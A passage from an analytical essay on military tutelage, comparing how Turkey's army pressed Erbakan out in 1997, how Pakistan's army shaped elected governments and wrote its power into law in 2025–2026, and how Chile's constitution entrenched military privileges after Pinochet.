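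On 21 May the chief public prosecutor asked the Constitutional Court to close the Welfare Party. On 10 June about 400 judges and prosecutors attended a general staff briefing, although the justice ministry had warned them that attending without authorisation would be a crime. The next day, according to Human Rights Watch (1998), the general staff declared that it would use weapons if necessary in the struggle against fundamentalism.

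Çiller's party, fearing a coup, said it would leave the coalition unless she became prime minister. Erbakan resigned on 18 June and gave Demirel a notarised list of 282 deputies who supported a government led by her. Demirel asked her rival Yılmaz to form a government instead. Yılmaz's coalition took office on 30 June and won a vote of confidence with outside support.

Turkish writers called the affair a "postmodern coup". By the definition used here, it was another memorandum, delivered through a constitutional body and followed by four months of pressure. Parliament kept meeting, and the officers took over no ministries.

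### What became of the eighteen recommendations

Gunay reviewed four years of implementation of the eighteen recommendations. Parliament passed laws on two of them, those on schooling and mosques. Executive bodies acted on nine and the courts on nine, with some overlap. Gunay lists no action for four, but one of these was only a general statement of secularism and another concerned relations with Iran.

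| Subject | What happened by spring 2001 |
|---|---|
| Eight-year schooling | Parliament passed the law in August 1997 by 277 votes to 242, and the lower grades of the state religious schools closed |
| Koran courses | The state closed 370, but an estimated 40,000 illegal courses remained |
| Mosques | A 1998 law put all of them under the state's religious affairs authority |
| Civil servants | The state punished about 3,000 for Islamist activity, with penalties from warnings to dismissal |
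| Sufi orders | No order is known to have closed |
| Officers expelled from the army | No known action to stop other public bodies from hiring them |
| Firearms | No new restrictions; a bill on pump-action rifles was waiting for a vote |

Schooling changed most. Enrolment in the religious Imam Hatip schools fell from 511,502 pupils in 1996–97 to 178,046 a year later and 91,620 in 2000–01. The closure of the lower grades explains much of the first fall. The second followed new rules that kept Imam Hatip graduates out of every university faculty except theology, which gave families less reason to choose the schools.

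Gunay warns that officials seldom linked their actions to specific recommendations, so his classification rests partly on judgement. He also warns that some of the actions might have happened anyway. The entry on Sufi orders shows how much depends on classification. It lists an army boycott of companies with Islamist owners and the prosecution of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, yet Gunay counts the recommendation to end the orders' activities as one on which the state had taken no known action.

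Whether a measure succeeded depended heavily on who had to carry it out. A single law could close the lower grades of schools that the state already ran. The religious orders had survived more than seventy years of prohibition, so there was no legal body for a minister to abolish. Local governments run by Welfare mayors had hired the expelled soldiers, and Gunay could not establish whether they had stopped doing so. The general staff wanted to collect every pump-action rifle in the country, but the police refused because it would have cost about $162 million.

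The army met no such obstacles with measures it could carry out alone. It set up a Western Study Group, which ordered garrisons to gather information on officials, associations and local media. A July 1997 protocol with the interior ministry allowed military units to intervene in public disorder without a governor's approval.

Civilian governments also softened some of the recommendations. The council had wanted to put Koran courses under the education ministry. The army had brought down the previous government over religious education, but in August 1997 Yılmaz's government gave the courses to the religious affairs authority, whose clerics were friendlier to them. Two years later parliament lowered the minimum age for attending in summer. Sarlak writes that no government decision between 1984 and the mid-2000s went against the council's recommendations, but the transfer of the Koran courses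 appears to be an exception.

### An army's will or a secular coalition's

On one reading, the generals imposed their will. They planned the warning in advance, wrote the list themselves and threatened force in the week before the resignation. They also pressured some of the civilians who appeared to support them. Officers summoned the owner of one pro-government newspaper, which then changed its editorial line, and General Bir went to an editorial meeting of the secular daily Milliyet to rebuke its columnists.

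Turkish courts later adopted this reading. In 2018 an Ankara court sentenced 21 people to life in prison, including Bir and the former chief of the general staff. Daily Sabah's *Detailed verdict on 1997 coup outlines plot against Turkish government* (2018) summarises the court's finding that a secret alliance, mostly of generals, plotted to topple Erbakan. Duvar English's *Turkey's top appeals court upholds convictions in 'post-modern coup' case* reports that Bir's sentence survived appeal. The verdict is weak evidence on its own, because the political balance had reversed by then. The president was now Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who had received a prison sentence and lost his post as mayor of Istanbul during the campaign against Islamists.

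The other reading is that the army led a coalition that already existed. Nearly four-fifths of voters had chosen parties other than Erbakan's in 1995. The president of the country's highest appeals court had attacked the government's attitude to secularism in September 1996, months before the council's meeting. Human Rights Watch, which criticised the army's role, noted that the military regularly came first in polls on the most respected institutions and had the support of unions, some business groups and most of the press. Cizre believes that such consent did more than coercion to keep the army dominant. A majority of elected deputies passed the schooling law after Erbakan had left office.

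An organisation could support the campaign without supporting tutelage. In January 1997 TÜSİAD, the association of Turkey's largest companies, published a report that called for the armed forces to confine themselves to national defence. A few months later it joined the groups demanding that the government resign.

The two readings fit different parts of the story. The programme needed civilian allies and stalled where they were missing or unwilling, as with the police and the rifles. But opposition from unions and newspapers had not removed Erbakan. His coalition broke when his partner's deputies feared a coup, which only the army could threaten. Scandal and quarrels had already weakened the coalition, so it might have fallen later anyway, but the threat determined when it fell and probably who came next.

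Yılmaz, who owed his office to these events, said in March 1998 that fighting fundamentalism was the government's job and that the army should mind its own business. The general staff publicly accused him of speaking out of personal ambition. The army's allies in the large union and business confederations sided with it, and Yılmaz tried to calm the dispute. The high command needed formal votes so little that in 2001 it supported a reform giving civilians a majority on the council. According to Cizre, it did so because the commanders knew a change in membership would not by itself reduce their influence.

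## Military control behind elected governments in Pakistan

Pakistan's army relied for decades on private understandings with presidents, judges and politicians, whereas Turkey's commanders made their demands through a constitutional council. Pakistan's army has only recently written much of its power into law. *Asim Munir’s elevation signals an authoritarian Pakistan* (Sheikh, 2025) counts three periods of direct army rule: 1958 to 1971, 1977 to 1988 and 1999 to 2008. At other times, civilians have held office while the army kept the leading say over policy on India, Afghanistan, nuclear weapons and much of internal security. Pakistanis call the army command and its intelligence services "the establishment".

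### The terms of 1988

General Zia-ul-Haq, who had ruled since 1977, died in a plane crash in August 1988. In the November election Benazir Bhutto's Pakistan People's Party (PPP) won 94 of 207 seats, against 56 for its main rival, but the army was reluctant to hand over power. Khalid and Sajid (2021), in *Power Sharing in Pakistan*, collect several accounts of the terms on which it agreed. The longest comes from the political scientist Saeed Shafqat:

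- no interference in officers' appointments or terms of service
- a large defence budget
- no foreign policy without the army's participation, above all on Afghanistan and Kashmir
- General Mirza Aslam Beg to remain army chief
- Zia's foreign minister, Sahibzada Yaqub Khan, to keep his post
- PPP support for Ghulam Ishaq Khan, a civilian whom the army trusted, as president for five years

PPP leaders admitted only that they had promised to stay out of army affairs and take no revenge. Army officers said they had made suggestions and denied any deal. Bhutto's first steps in office fit the longer list of promises, since she kept the foreign minister and her party helped elect Ishaq Khan. If Shafqat's account is right, these were tacit reserved domains of the kind Valenzuela described.

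Bhutto and the army soon disagreed over internal security. The army wanted martial law or military courts in the troubled province of Sindh, but Bhutto refused to allow a parallel military government. In her second term, which began in 1993, she was more careful. She immediately endorsed a larger army operation in Sindh in 1994 and would not cut the defence budget despite severe economic pressure.

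Shafqat's list does not include nuclear weapons. A National Command Authority chaired by the prime minister formally oversees them today, but the Strategic Plans Division, a military body, manages the stockpile.

Civilians could sometimes overrule the army even on foreign policy. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Beg wanted to back Iraq and publicly called the government anti-Muslim for siding with the United States. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, who had succeeded Bhutto, kept to his policy, which caused a lasting rift with the army.

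### Elections, spies, defectors, judges and the press

The army's influence begins at elections, when it chooses whom to help. Before the 1988 vote, nine right-wing parties formed an alliance against the PPP. A former head of Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), the military's main intelligence agency, later confirmed that the ISI had given the alliance money and logistical help. The alliance won the 1990 election under Sharif, and Bhutto called that election a fraud. Khalid and Sajid find no solid evidence of fraud, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that Beg and the head of the ISI at the time of the election had unlawfully helped to finance her opponents.

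The army shifted its support between parties. When Sharif fell out with the army in 1993, Bhutto repaired her relations with it. The political scientist Aqil Shah, whom Khalid and Sajid cite, thinks Pakistani politicians out of office will make almost any compromise with the army to get back in. Their rivalry gives officers a choice of civilian partners, so a prime minister who resists the army can expect the opposition to offer it better terms.

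The ISI formally answers to the prime minister, but three prime ministers have quarrelled with the army over who should run it. Bhutto replaced its head with a retired general in May 1989. Sharif appointed his own candidate in March 1992 without waiting for a list of names from army headquarters. Imran Khan held up the army's choice for several weeks in October 2021. Each lost office within fifteen months, though each also had other disputes with the army.

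A government can also fall if enough of its members of parliament change sides. In October 1989 the opposition moved a vote of no confidence in Bhutto, and the bidding for votes became known as "horse trading". According to Nisar Ali Khan, who was close to Sharif, Beg took part in the attempt to bring her down. The motion failed by 12 votes, so the army's ability to influence a vote in parliament did not guarantee the result.

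Evidence of pressure on judges rarely comes to light. In October 1988 the Supreme Court held that Zia had unlawfully dissolved parliament earlier that year, but did not restore the old assembly. The News' *Constitutional amendments* reports that Beg claimed in 1993 to have advised the court against restoring it. His claim shows that an army chief thought it natural to advise judges on a pending case. He may not have changed the ruling, though, since new elections were only weeks away and the judges might have preferred to let them go ahead.

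Pressure on the media is often just as hard to trace to an order. In the spring of 2018, a few months before an election, cable companies dropped Geo News, a leading private channel, across much of the country, although the broadcasting regulator had not told them to. Soon afterwards the newspaper Dawn printed an interview in which Sharif criticised the handling of militants who had attacked India, and it then had trouble getting copies delivered in many areas.

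### Dismissal by presidential order, 1985 to 1997

For twelve years the constitution gave the president a faster way to remove a prime minister. Zia restored a parliament in 1985 and chose Muhammad Khan Junejo as prime minister. Junejo's first question was when martial law would end. Zia wanted a check on him and proposed letting the president dismiss the government. According to Dawn, the assembly refused even to discuss the first bill, in September 1985. A reworded version became part of the Eighth Amendment later that year.

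The new Article 58(2)(b) let the president dissolve the National Assembly if he judged that the government could no longer be carried on in accordance with the constitution and that new elections were necessary. Dissolution also ended the prime minister's government, so a prime minister could not count on finishing a term. The same amendment gave the president, not the prime minister, the power to appoint the heads of the army, navy and air force.

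| Date | Prime minister dismissed | President | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May 1988 | Junejo | Zia | Ruled the dissolution unlawful but did not restore the assembly |
| 6 August 1990 | Bhutto | Ishaq Khan | Upheld it |
| 18 April 1993 | Sharif | Ishaq Khan | Restored Sharif and the assembly by ten votes to one |
| 5 November 1996 | Bhutto | Farooq Leghari | Upheld it |

The News' *President as Big Brother* reports some critics' view that the constitutional article let the establishment press presidents into dismissing governments. The case is stronger for some dismissals than for others. Zia was both president and army chief. Bhutto said in 1990 that the army had pushed Ishaq Khan to dismiss her, and her quarrels with it over Sindh and the ISI make this plausible. But Leghari, who dismissed her in 1996, came from her own party and was by then in a bitter dispute with her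 over the appointment of judges. She had also kept out of the army's affairs in her second term. Khalid and Sajid say only that the army gave Leghari some support against her.

In May 1993 the Supreme Court ruled almost unanimously against President Ishaq Khan and restored Sharif, the elected prime minister. The ruling did not settle who governed, because the two men went on obstructing each other. The army chief, General Abdul Waheed Kakar, then presented a formula for ending the deadlock. On 18 July, less than two months after the ruling, Sharif recommended dissolving the National Assembly and resigned, and Ishaq Khan resigned too.

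On 6 January 1997, under a caretaker government, Leghari supplemented these powers with a formal Council for Defence and National Security, in which the president, the prime minister and four other ministers would sit with the military commanders. The council resembled the Turkish one that confronted Erbakan the following month, but it did not last. Sharif won 137 of 207 seats in February, which gave him enough support to change the constitution. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished the president's power of dismissal that year.

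Two years later the army removed Sharif in a coup. Article 58(2)(b) may have made coups less necessary, because it offered a legal way to remove a prime minister while parliament and parties survived. One case cannot establish this, and Sharif had also tried to replace the army chief. The new ruler, General Pervez Musharraf, restored the power in 2003 but required each dissolution to be referred to the Supreme Court. Parliament abolished the power again in 2010.

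### The hybrid system since 2018

With the article gone, a prime minister could again be removed only by judges or a majority in parliament. The Supreme Court disqualified Sharif, then in his third term, in 2017. Another court sentenced him to prison less than three weeks before the July 2018 election. Imran Khan's party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), won the most seats and formed a coalition with smaller parties. Khan's opponents called him "selected" rather than elected, while the army denied helping him. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) dates Pakistan's current "hybrid" system, in which civilians and the army govern together, from 2018.

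Khan depended on small allied parties. After his dispute with the army over the ISI, the army signalled that it was neutral, and several of these allies moved to the opposition. The deputy speaker blocked a vote of no confidence, but the Supreme Court ordered parliament to hold it. Khan lost on 10 April 2022, when 174 of the assembly's 342 members voted against him, two more than the motion needed. He first blamed the United States and then the army chief, General Qamar Javed Bajwa.

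Khan's removal followed the constitution, and his government had angered many politicians who needed no encouragement to oppose him. The army may still have contributed without organising anything. If politicians believed it had been holding the coalition together, they had reason to leave once it stopped. In his farewell speech in November 2022, Bajwa said the army had interfered in politics unconstitutionally for decades but had decided in February 2021 to stop.

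The army's relations with Khan then became openly hostile. After his arrest in May 2023, his supporters attacked military buildings, and the authorities detained thousands of people. In January 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a decision that took away PTI's election symbol, a cricket bat. Many voters who cannot read rely on these symbols to find a party on the ballot. Courts gave Khan three prison sentences in the ten days before the February election. His candidates had to stand as independents, yet they won more seats than any party. Many people alleged that officials had altered results to stop them from winning more, but the election authorities rejected this. The PPP and Sharif's party, the PML-N, formed a government under Sharif's brother Shehbaz.

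That government lacked the two-thirds majority it needed to amend the constitution without help. The seats it lacked were among those reserved for women and religious minorities, which parties receive in proportion to their election results. In July 2024 the Supreme Court awarded PTI a share of them. In October parliament passed the Twenty-sixth Amendment, which gave politicians more say over judicial appointments and created special benches for constitutional cases. One of these benches reversed the award in June 2025, and the seats went to the governing parties and their allies. Five months later, the government used its enlarged majority to change the army's place in the constitution.

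### From informal power to law

General Asim Munir became army chief in November 2022 for a three-year term. The first change came in November 2024, when parliament lengthened the terms of all service chiefs to five years and removed an age limit for generals of his rank. This allowed him to stay until 2027, and parliament gave up the chance to choose a new chief in 2025.

In May 2025 Pakistan and India fought for four days, and both claimed victory. The government then made Munir a field marshal, a five-star rank that only Ayub Khan, the country's first military ruler, had held before. Sheikh considered the promotion important mainly as a symbol, but in November parliament attached new legal privileges to the rank.

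The Twenty-seventh Amendment took five days to go from the cabinet to the president's signature. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) makes the army chief also Chief of the Defence Forces, ranking above the heads of the navy and air force. The amendment abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, which had represented all three services at the highest level since 1976. It also created a commander of the nuclear forces, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the army chief's recommendation.

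A field marshal now keeps the rank, its privileges and the uniform for life. Parliament can remove him only by the procedure for impeaching a president, which requires a two-thirds majority rather than the simple majority needed to remove a prime minister. He also shares the president's immunity, which the amendment extended from the term of office to life. The amendment gives the protection from removal to holders of five-star rank, not to the new command post as Chatham House describes, so a later army chief without that rank would hold the command without the protection. Much of the bargain is therefore personal to Munir, and other officers have less reason to defend it than they would a guaranteed budget.

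The same amendment moved constitutional cases from the Supreme Court to a new Federal Constitutional Court, whose first judges the president appointed on the prime minister's advice. The International Commission of Jurists' *Pakistan* (2025) notes that judges hold only five of the thirteen seats on the commission that will choose later judges. High court judges who refuse a transfer to another court now face disciplinary proceedings. The amendment also bars every court from questioning a constitutional amendment, regardless of earlier judgments. A ruling like the one that restored Sharif in 1993 would now have to come from a court whose first judges the government chose.

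The next day, an ordinary law restarted Munir's five-year term from the date of his appointment to the new post, so it runs until 2030. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) also bars courts from questioning the appointment of the nuclear commander. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif appointed the first commander, General Aamer Raza, in July 2026.

The cabinet, both houses of parliament and the president all approved the Defence Forces of Pakistan Act on 20 August 2026. The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act* (2026) reports that an opposition member complained about not receiving a copy. The law minister replied that the bills were on members' tablets and that members should learn to use technology. The opposition leader asked for two or three days to read the bills. He did not get the extra time and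 walked out with his colleagues.

The *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (The Gazette of Pakistan, 2026) gives the army chief operational command of all three services and makes him the prime minister's principal military adviser. He can dismiss or retain members of any service and waive their retirement age, but he cannot remove the heads of the navy and air force. The Act and the orders he issues under it override any conflicting law. Parliament backdated the Act to November 2025. A companion bill replaced the joint chiefs with the army chief in the law on the nuclear authority.

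The Act leaves the government some formal powers. The army chief is responsible to the government for his command, and the government writes the rules for carrying out the Act. A simple majority in parliament could repeal the Act, but not the constitutional provisions behind it.

### The government's defence

The government presents the new command as a military reform. The statement of reasons in the National Assembly of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026) calls the 2025 fighting a "textbook demonstration" of cooperation between the services. This is an odd argument for the change, because the services cooperated under the old structure. A retired four-star general gave Dawn a better argument, recalling that in the 1971 war with India the navy learned from the radio that fighting had begun, and that it lost the ship Khyber to an Indian missile.

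An article in South Asian Voices argues that a single commander lowers the risk of accidental escalation, avoids duplicate spending, and can give security assurances to the United States, China and the Gulf states without other military offices constraining him. That would make the army chief a more effective diplomat, but this is a benefit only if one accepts that diplomacy is part of his job.

Ministers defended the amendment on political grounds as well. DW reported that Shehbaz Sharif called it a step towards national unity and harmony between institutions. Deputy Prime Minister Ishaq Dar told Aaj English TV that many countries have constitutional courts and that the Charter of Democracy had promised one. Bhutto and Nawaz Sharif signed that charter in 2006, also promising in it not to seek the army's help to win power or bring down a government.

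The argument for joint command is reasonable, and many democracies have a single military chief. But joint operations do not require the chief to come from the army every time, let alone to have lifelong immunity from prosecution.

The governing parties may have had other motives. Chatham House notes that the same amendment gave lifelong immunity to President Asif Ali Zardari, who faced corruption allegations in the 1990s but was not convicted. His party, the PPP, reportedly insisted on it. The PML-N reportedly agreed to the amendment only after the army guaranteed that the party's shaky government would survive. If so, both sides were seeking protection against future governments. In terms of the no-coup condition, Munir's legal safeguards make civilians less likely to withdraw what he has gained.

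### Tutelage or military rule

The International Bar Association's human rights institute says that the amendment codifies a dominance the army already had. Andreopoulos, in *For Pakistan's army, with greater power comes greater impunity*, goes further and calls it a "legislative takeover". Munir has acquired a privileged position inside the civilian institutions that earlier military rulers pushed aside. Andreopoulos doubts that Shehbaz Sharif has any serious power over him. He also thinks the arrangement is already proving more durable than open military rule and does less harm to Pakistan abroad. A year is too short to judge durability, since Ayub Khan, Zia and Musharraf each ruled for nearly a decade or longer.

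Several facts still favour calling this tutelage. Civilians hold the cabinet, and Munir has not tried to replace them. The army needed civilians' votes for each legal change, and the governing parties seem to have got something in return, which suggests real bargaining. Civilian leaders also bear the blame for the economy, as Cook's account of armies that rule without governing predicts.

The case for calling Pakistan's system military rule rests more on the elections than on the new laws. A military veto over defence leaves voters in control of other policies only if they can choose who makes them. In 2024 the most popular party could not use its symbol and its leader was in prison. If the army also decides which parties may win, its influence extends in principle to every policy, including those it never comments on. Pakistan would then lack even Valenzuela's minimal democracy, in which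 the winners of national elections form the government. "Tutelage" would no longer describe the system, because the term refers to military constraints on an elected government.

How far the army controlled the 2024 election result remains in dispute, and a coalition of the second and third parties is normal in a parliamentary system. But the pressure on PTI went well beyond defending reserved domains. "Military tutelage" still describes how offices are divided in Pakistan, but it probably understates the army's share of power. The next general election is due in 2029, while Munir is still in command. An opposition party winning and taking office against his wishes would be strong evidence that civilians had kept more power than the laws of 2025 and 2026 suggest.

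## Reserved domains written into law in Chile

Chile's military government, which ruled from 1973 to 1990, wrote most of its army's privileges into law before any elected politician took office, whereas Pakistan's army needed civilian votes to do the same. The Chilean government used a constitution in 1980, a negotiated revision in 1989 and a group of statutes from its last months in power. The core provisions lasted until 2005.

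### The 1980 constitution and the 1989 revision

The junta itself approved the constitution and put it to a plebiscite on 11 September 1980, according to the official *Texto de la Constitución Política de la República de Chile* (1980). Many people suspected fraud. Aguero, in *The Military in the Constitutions of the Southern Cone Countries*, compared the text in the mid-1980s with the constitutions of Argentina, Brazil, Uruguay and Spain, and found it the only one "overtly and broadly designed to prevent civilian control".

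Under the previous constitution, the president appointed senior officers with the Senate's approval. The new one gave Congress no part in appointments. The president had to choose each commander from the five most senior generals, and could dismiss him before his four-year term ended only if the National Security Council agreed.

Officers controlled that council because the heads of the army, navy, air force and national police held four of its seven seats. The presidents of the republic, the Senate and the Supreme Court held the others. Any two members could call a meeting and four made a quorum, so the officers could meet without civilians. The council also chose four senators and two of the seven members of the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled on constitutional disputes.

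In October 1988 Pinochet asked voters for eight more years as president and lost by 55 percent to 43. The opposition could now bargain over the constitution, but the government still held power. *Reforma de la Constitución Política de la República de Chile de 1980* reproduces the opposition's demands, which included a fully elected Congress, commanders whom the president could dismiss at will, and more civilians on the council.

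The two sides agreed on 54 changes, which went to a plebiscite in July 1989, according to the Fundación Jaime Guzmán (2009), named after one of the constitution's main drafters. The changes lifted a ban on parties with "totalitarian" ideologies and added elected seats to the Senate, which diluted the nine appointed members but did not remove them. They also gave the council a fourth civilian, the comptroller general, so the officers could no longer outvote the civilians. But the civilians still needed at least one officer's vote to dismiss a commander, and Pinochet had indirectly named two of the four civilians.

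### What each provision blocked

A temporary article of the constitution let Pinochet stay on as army chief for eight more years. He set up an advisory committee of about fifty staff to follow every area of national policy for him. His protection from dismissal also covered the police chief, General Rodolfo Stange. In 1994 a court convicted a group of policemen over the murder of three communists, and Aylwin's successor, Eduardo Frei, asked Stange to retire. Stange refused, and Frei had no legal means of removing him. Stange stayed in the post until 1995.

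A 1990 statute on the armed forces kept most military policy out of civilian hands:

- **Careers:** the president could promote or retire an officer only if the officer's commander proposed it
- **Doctrine and education:** civilians could not change military doctrine or what the academies taught
- **Intelligence:** officers alone controlled military intelligence
- **Money:** the budget could not fall below its 1989 level in real terms, and a separate law gave the forces a share of copper revenue

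Other laws protected officers from having to answer for the past. A 1978 amnesty shielded them from prosecution for human rights abuses. The government induced older Supreme Court judges to retire and appointed about half of the court that would interpret the amnesty. Congress could not impeach anyone for acts committed before 11 March 1990, the day Aylwin took office. When deputies tried to impeach Pinochet in 1998, they could therefore cite only his conduct as army chief under elected governments, and they lost by 62 votes to 55.

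The electoral system protected the army's civilian allies. Each district elected two members from lists of up to two candidates, and a list won both seats only if it received at least twice as many votes as the runner-up. In a contest between two lists, 34 percent of the vote thus won as many seats as 66 percent. Valenzuela calculated the effect in the December 1989 election, leaving out small lists on the far right:

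| Chamber | Vote for the main right-wing list | Share of contested seats |
|---|---|---|
| Lower house | 33.35% | 40% (48 of 120) |
| Senate | 33.28% | 42% |

Most electoral systems favour some parties over others, but Valenzuela objected to Chile's because its designers intended it to favour the right.

### How the provisions protected one another

The National Security Council chose four of the nine appointed senators, a former head of each of the three armed services and of the police. The president and other state bodies, such as the Supreme Court, chose the other five, who included former judges, a former minister and a former university rector. All nine received their seats before the elected government took office.

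The right held 16 of the 38 elected Senate seats, or 42 percent. Aylwin's coalition, the Concertación, held the other 22 and would have had a comfortable majority without the appointed senators, who raised the right's total to 25 out of 47. The Concertación had won the presidency and most of the elected seats in both chambers, but it could not pass an ordinary law without help from its opponents.

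Any bill to abolish the appointed senators had to pass a Senate in which they voted. Together with the right's elected senators, they formed a majority that could also protect the electoral law that gave the right extra seats and the rules that prevented a president from dismissing commanders. Constitutional amendments needed even larger majorities, so the system could survive even if some on the right voted to change it.

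Aylwin tested this in March 1992 with a bill to change the rules on military appointments, promotions and retirements. The Independent Democratic Union, the party closest to Pinochet, rejected it at once. National Renewal, the more moderate party of the right, was willing to discuss it after the local elections in June. The armed forces lobbied National Renewal hard, and by the end of the year the bill had no chance. Frei later failed to win the votes to abolish the appointed seats or to make commanders removable.

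The laws did not cover an investigation into the finances of Pinochet's family, and this gap caused both of the army's shows of force against Aylwin.

### The troop alert of December 1990

The congressional inquiry behind the alert concerned cheques the army had written over ten years to Pinochet's son, a partner in a company the army eventually bought for several million dollars. Weeks reports that Pinochet was already considering a negotiated retirement, but wanted to stay until after an official report on human rights violations came out, so that he could speak for the army.

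Weeks's account, which draws on an interview with Pinochet's envoy, General Jorge Ballerino, describes the alert as a response to defence minister Patricio Rojas's demand that Pinochet resign. Rojas denied at the time that he had made the demand. The army's second-in-command told Rojas that the alert was an exercise in "security, readiness and coordination".

The official channels were of little use to Aylwin. He did not convene the National Security Council, because its four officers and four civilians might have tied, making his government look powerless. Instead, Enrique Correa, a socialist minister, negotiated privately with Ballerino.

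The army wanted the inquiry to leave Pinochet alone, and it wanted an end to what it considered a smear campaign. According to press reports, it also wanted Rojas dismissed. After clearing Pinochet, the congressional commission passed the case to the Council for the Defence of the State, a body of state lawyers, where politicians expected it to take years. Rojas kept his post, so if those reports were right, the government refused one of the army's demands, although Weeks concludes that it gave in to all of them.

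### The deployment of May 1993

The state lawyers decided on 24 April 1993 that the evidence about the cheques justified court proceedings. Pinochet believed that the earlier settlement had closed the case permanently. In May La Nación, a newspaper with ties to the government, reported on its front page that the case was open again. According to El Mercurio de Valparaíso's *Los cheques del hijo de Pinochet y el episodio del "Boinazo"* (2016), Ballerino showed Pinochet a copy, and Pinochet took the story as part of an orchestrated attack on him.

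On 28 May, while Aylwin was in northern Europe promoting Chile's stability to potential investors, the army's generals met in the armed forces building, opposite the presidential palace. About forty commandos stood outside in combat dress with automatic rifles and bazookas. The affair became known as the Boinazo, after the commandos' black berets, or *boinas*.

The government's own analysts traced the deployment to more than a headline. The Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *La "Manifestación" del Ejército* (1993), an internal report written a week later, argues that the army's legal and political protection had begun to fail:

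- **The amnesty:** on 30 December 1992 the Supreme Court ruled for the first time that it did not cover kidnapping, which counts as a continuing crime, and that it did not stop judges from investigating
- **The courts:** the Senate removed a Supreme Court judge, Hernán Cereceda, with the votes of three National Renewal senators, although the National Security Council had met over the case
- **The right:** an army captain had taken part in tapping the telephone of Sebastián Piñera, a National Renewal senator, which turned part of the party against the army
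- **The statute on the armed forces:** in April 1993 Aylwin dropped his proposals on promotions and asked only for the power to retire officers, so his bill had a chance again

The ministry suggested that the army may have used troops partly because it no longer trusted the council to defend it. That distrust would explain why an army with so many legal powers put commandos on the street.

Correa and Ballerino again settled the dispute in private. The army wanted the cheque case closed and wanted Rojas and his undersecretary for the army, Marcos Sánchez, to leave office. It accused Sánchez of holding up promotions and other paperwork. It also complained about trials of soldiers, mostly for human rights abuses, and reportedly wanted a new amnesty. Reports put the trials at about 536 cases involving 800 or more soldiers.

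The government replaced Sánchez the following month. A joint working group arranged for officers to testify privately in human rights cases and looked for ways to speed up the trials. Members of the government visited the judge in the cheque case, who declared within days that it was outside his jurisdiction. But Rojas stayed, and there was no new amnesty.

Aylwin denied that anyone had negotiated. The Presidencia de la República de Chile's *Conferencia de prensa de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (1993) records him telling reporters on 11 June that a superior cannot negotiate with subordinates. He called the use of force to apply pressure "absolutely improper" and said the affair had confirmed his belief that his bill was needed. He also said he would not ask Congress to hurry the bill, which never passed.

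The Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia thought the army had damaged itself, because National Renewal, the Church and the main conservative newspapers had all rejected its methods and the other services had not joined in. The ministry was assessing its own government's strategy, so it had a motive to be optimistic. Weeks counts the episode as another success for the army. He is right about the cheques, because Frei ordered the state lawyers to drop the case in 1995, while the army was resisting the imprisonment of Manuel Contreras, Pinochet's former secret police chief. The army gained much less on the trials, and Contreras went to prison that year.

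### How much the provisions achieved

Martínez Sarrasague (2008), in *Subordinación militar al poder civil y "enclaves autoritarios" en Chile*, argues that these laws gave the army much less power than their drafters intended, partly because officers held back from using them. The National Security Council met only fifteen times up to 2000 and never took a vote. He suggests that officers may have wanted to protect their public image, or may have thought that a personal scandal of Pinochet's was not worth confronting the president over in the council.

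He also writes that the military members never convened the council, which is doubtful. The ministry's 1993 report describes the council's meeting over Cereceda as part of the army's effort to save the judges. By Martínez Sarrasague's own account, President Ricardo Lagos later called a meeting about Pinochet's prosecution after hearing that the commanders would call one if he did not. But neither meeting got the army what it wanted, so his broader point about the council stands.

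Governments also found unexpected powers in the laws. Under the 1990 statute, commanders "proposed" promotions, but the president had to "order" them before they took effect, and Aylwin declined to order some. An officer he passed over might have to retire once more junior officers rose above him, and commanders learned to propose people the president would accept. No officer implicated in human rights violations was promoted under Aylwin, according to research that Martínez Sarrasague cites.

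Similarly, Aylwin treated the military's guaranteed minimum budget as a maximum and raised it only in line with inflation, while the economy grew quickly. Military spending fell from 2.70 percent of national income in 1990 to 1.83 percent in 1994, and from 15.60 to 10.25 percent of the state budget.

Martínez Sarrasague credits the provisions with helping democracy. He argues that because governments could not purge the officer corps or slash the military's budget, they had to cooperate with the military, and Chile avoided revolts like the four in Argentina between 1987 and 1990. He admits he cannot identify a particular conflict that the provisions prevented. The comparison is also weak, because Argentina's army had lost a war and was deeply divided, while Chile's left power united and with substantial public support.

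The core provisions lasted fifteen years, which counts against the view that they achieved little. Aylwin could block promotions and hold down the budget, but he could not choose whom to promote or decide how the army spent its money. No president had appointed all the commanders until Pinochet retired in 1998. Martínez Sarrasague himself concludes that the appointed senators and the special majorities protected the army better than any power its commanders held. These rules worked without a threat or even a meeting, because to act, the government had to find votes it did not have. The council, by contrast, was useful only if officers used it openly against an elected president, which they rarely thought worthwhile.

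## The belief that the army guards the nation, and the clauses that support it

The constitution that protected Chile's army also made the armed forces guarantors of the country's institutional order. Officers in several countries have cited clauses like this to justify intervening in politics. The clauses appeal to officers who already hold a guardian ideology, the belief that they protect the nation or constitution and may overrule politicians to do so.

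### From disagreement to duty

The ideology starts from the idea, which most soldiers would accept, that governments come and go while the nation lasts. Its adherents also believe that the armed forces owe their loyalty to the nation rather than to the government of the day, and that officers can tell when the two conflict. An officer who believes this comes to see a bad policy as a threat to the nation they have sworn to protect, rather than as a mistake the government has the right to make. The officer therefore considers staying silent a failure of duty.

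Much then depends on who defines a threat. Cizre describes how Turkish commanders in the 1990s treated Islamic activism and Kurdish nationalism as more urgent security threats than any foreign one. The commanders had almost exclusive control over the definition of national security, so they could enlarge their responsibilities by changing it. Cizre adds that the army's dominance may have caused some of these problems, which the army then cited as reasons to stay dominant.

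The same belief can also accommodate different policies. Turkish officers had long considered themselves pioneers of westernisation as well as guardians of the state. But when the European Union made wider freedoms a condition of membership, the high command thought this was too much to concede. It argued that its fight against Islamic extremism was enough to prove its loyalty to the West.

### How officers acquire the belief

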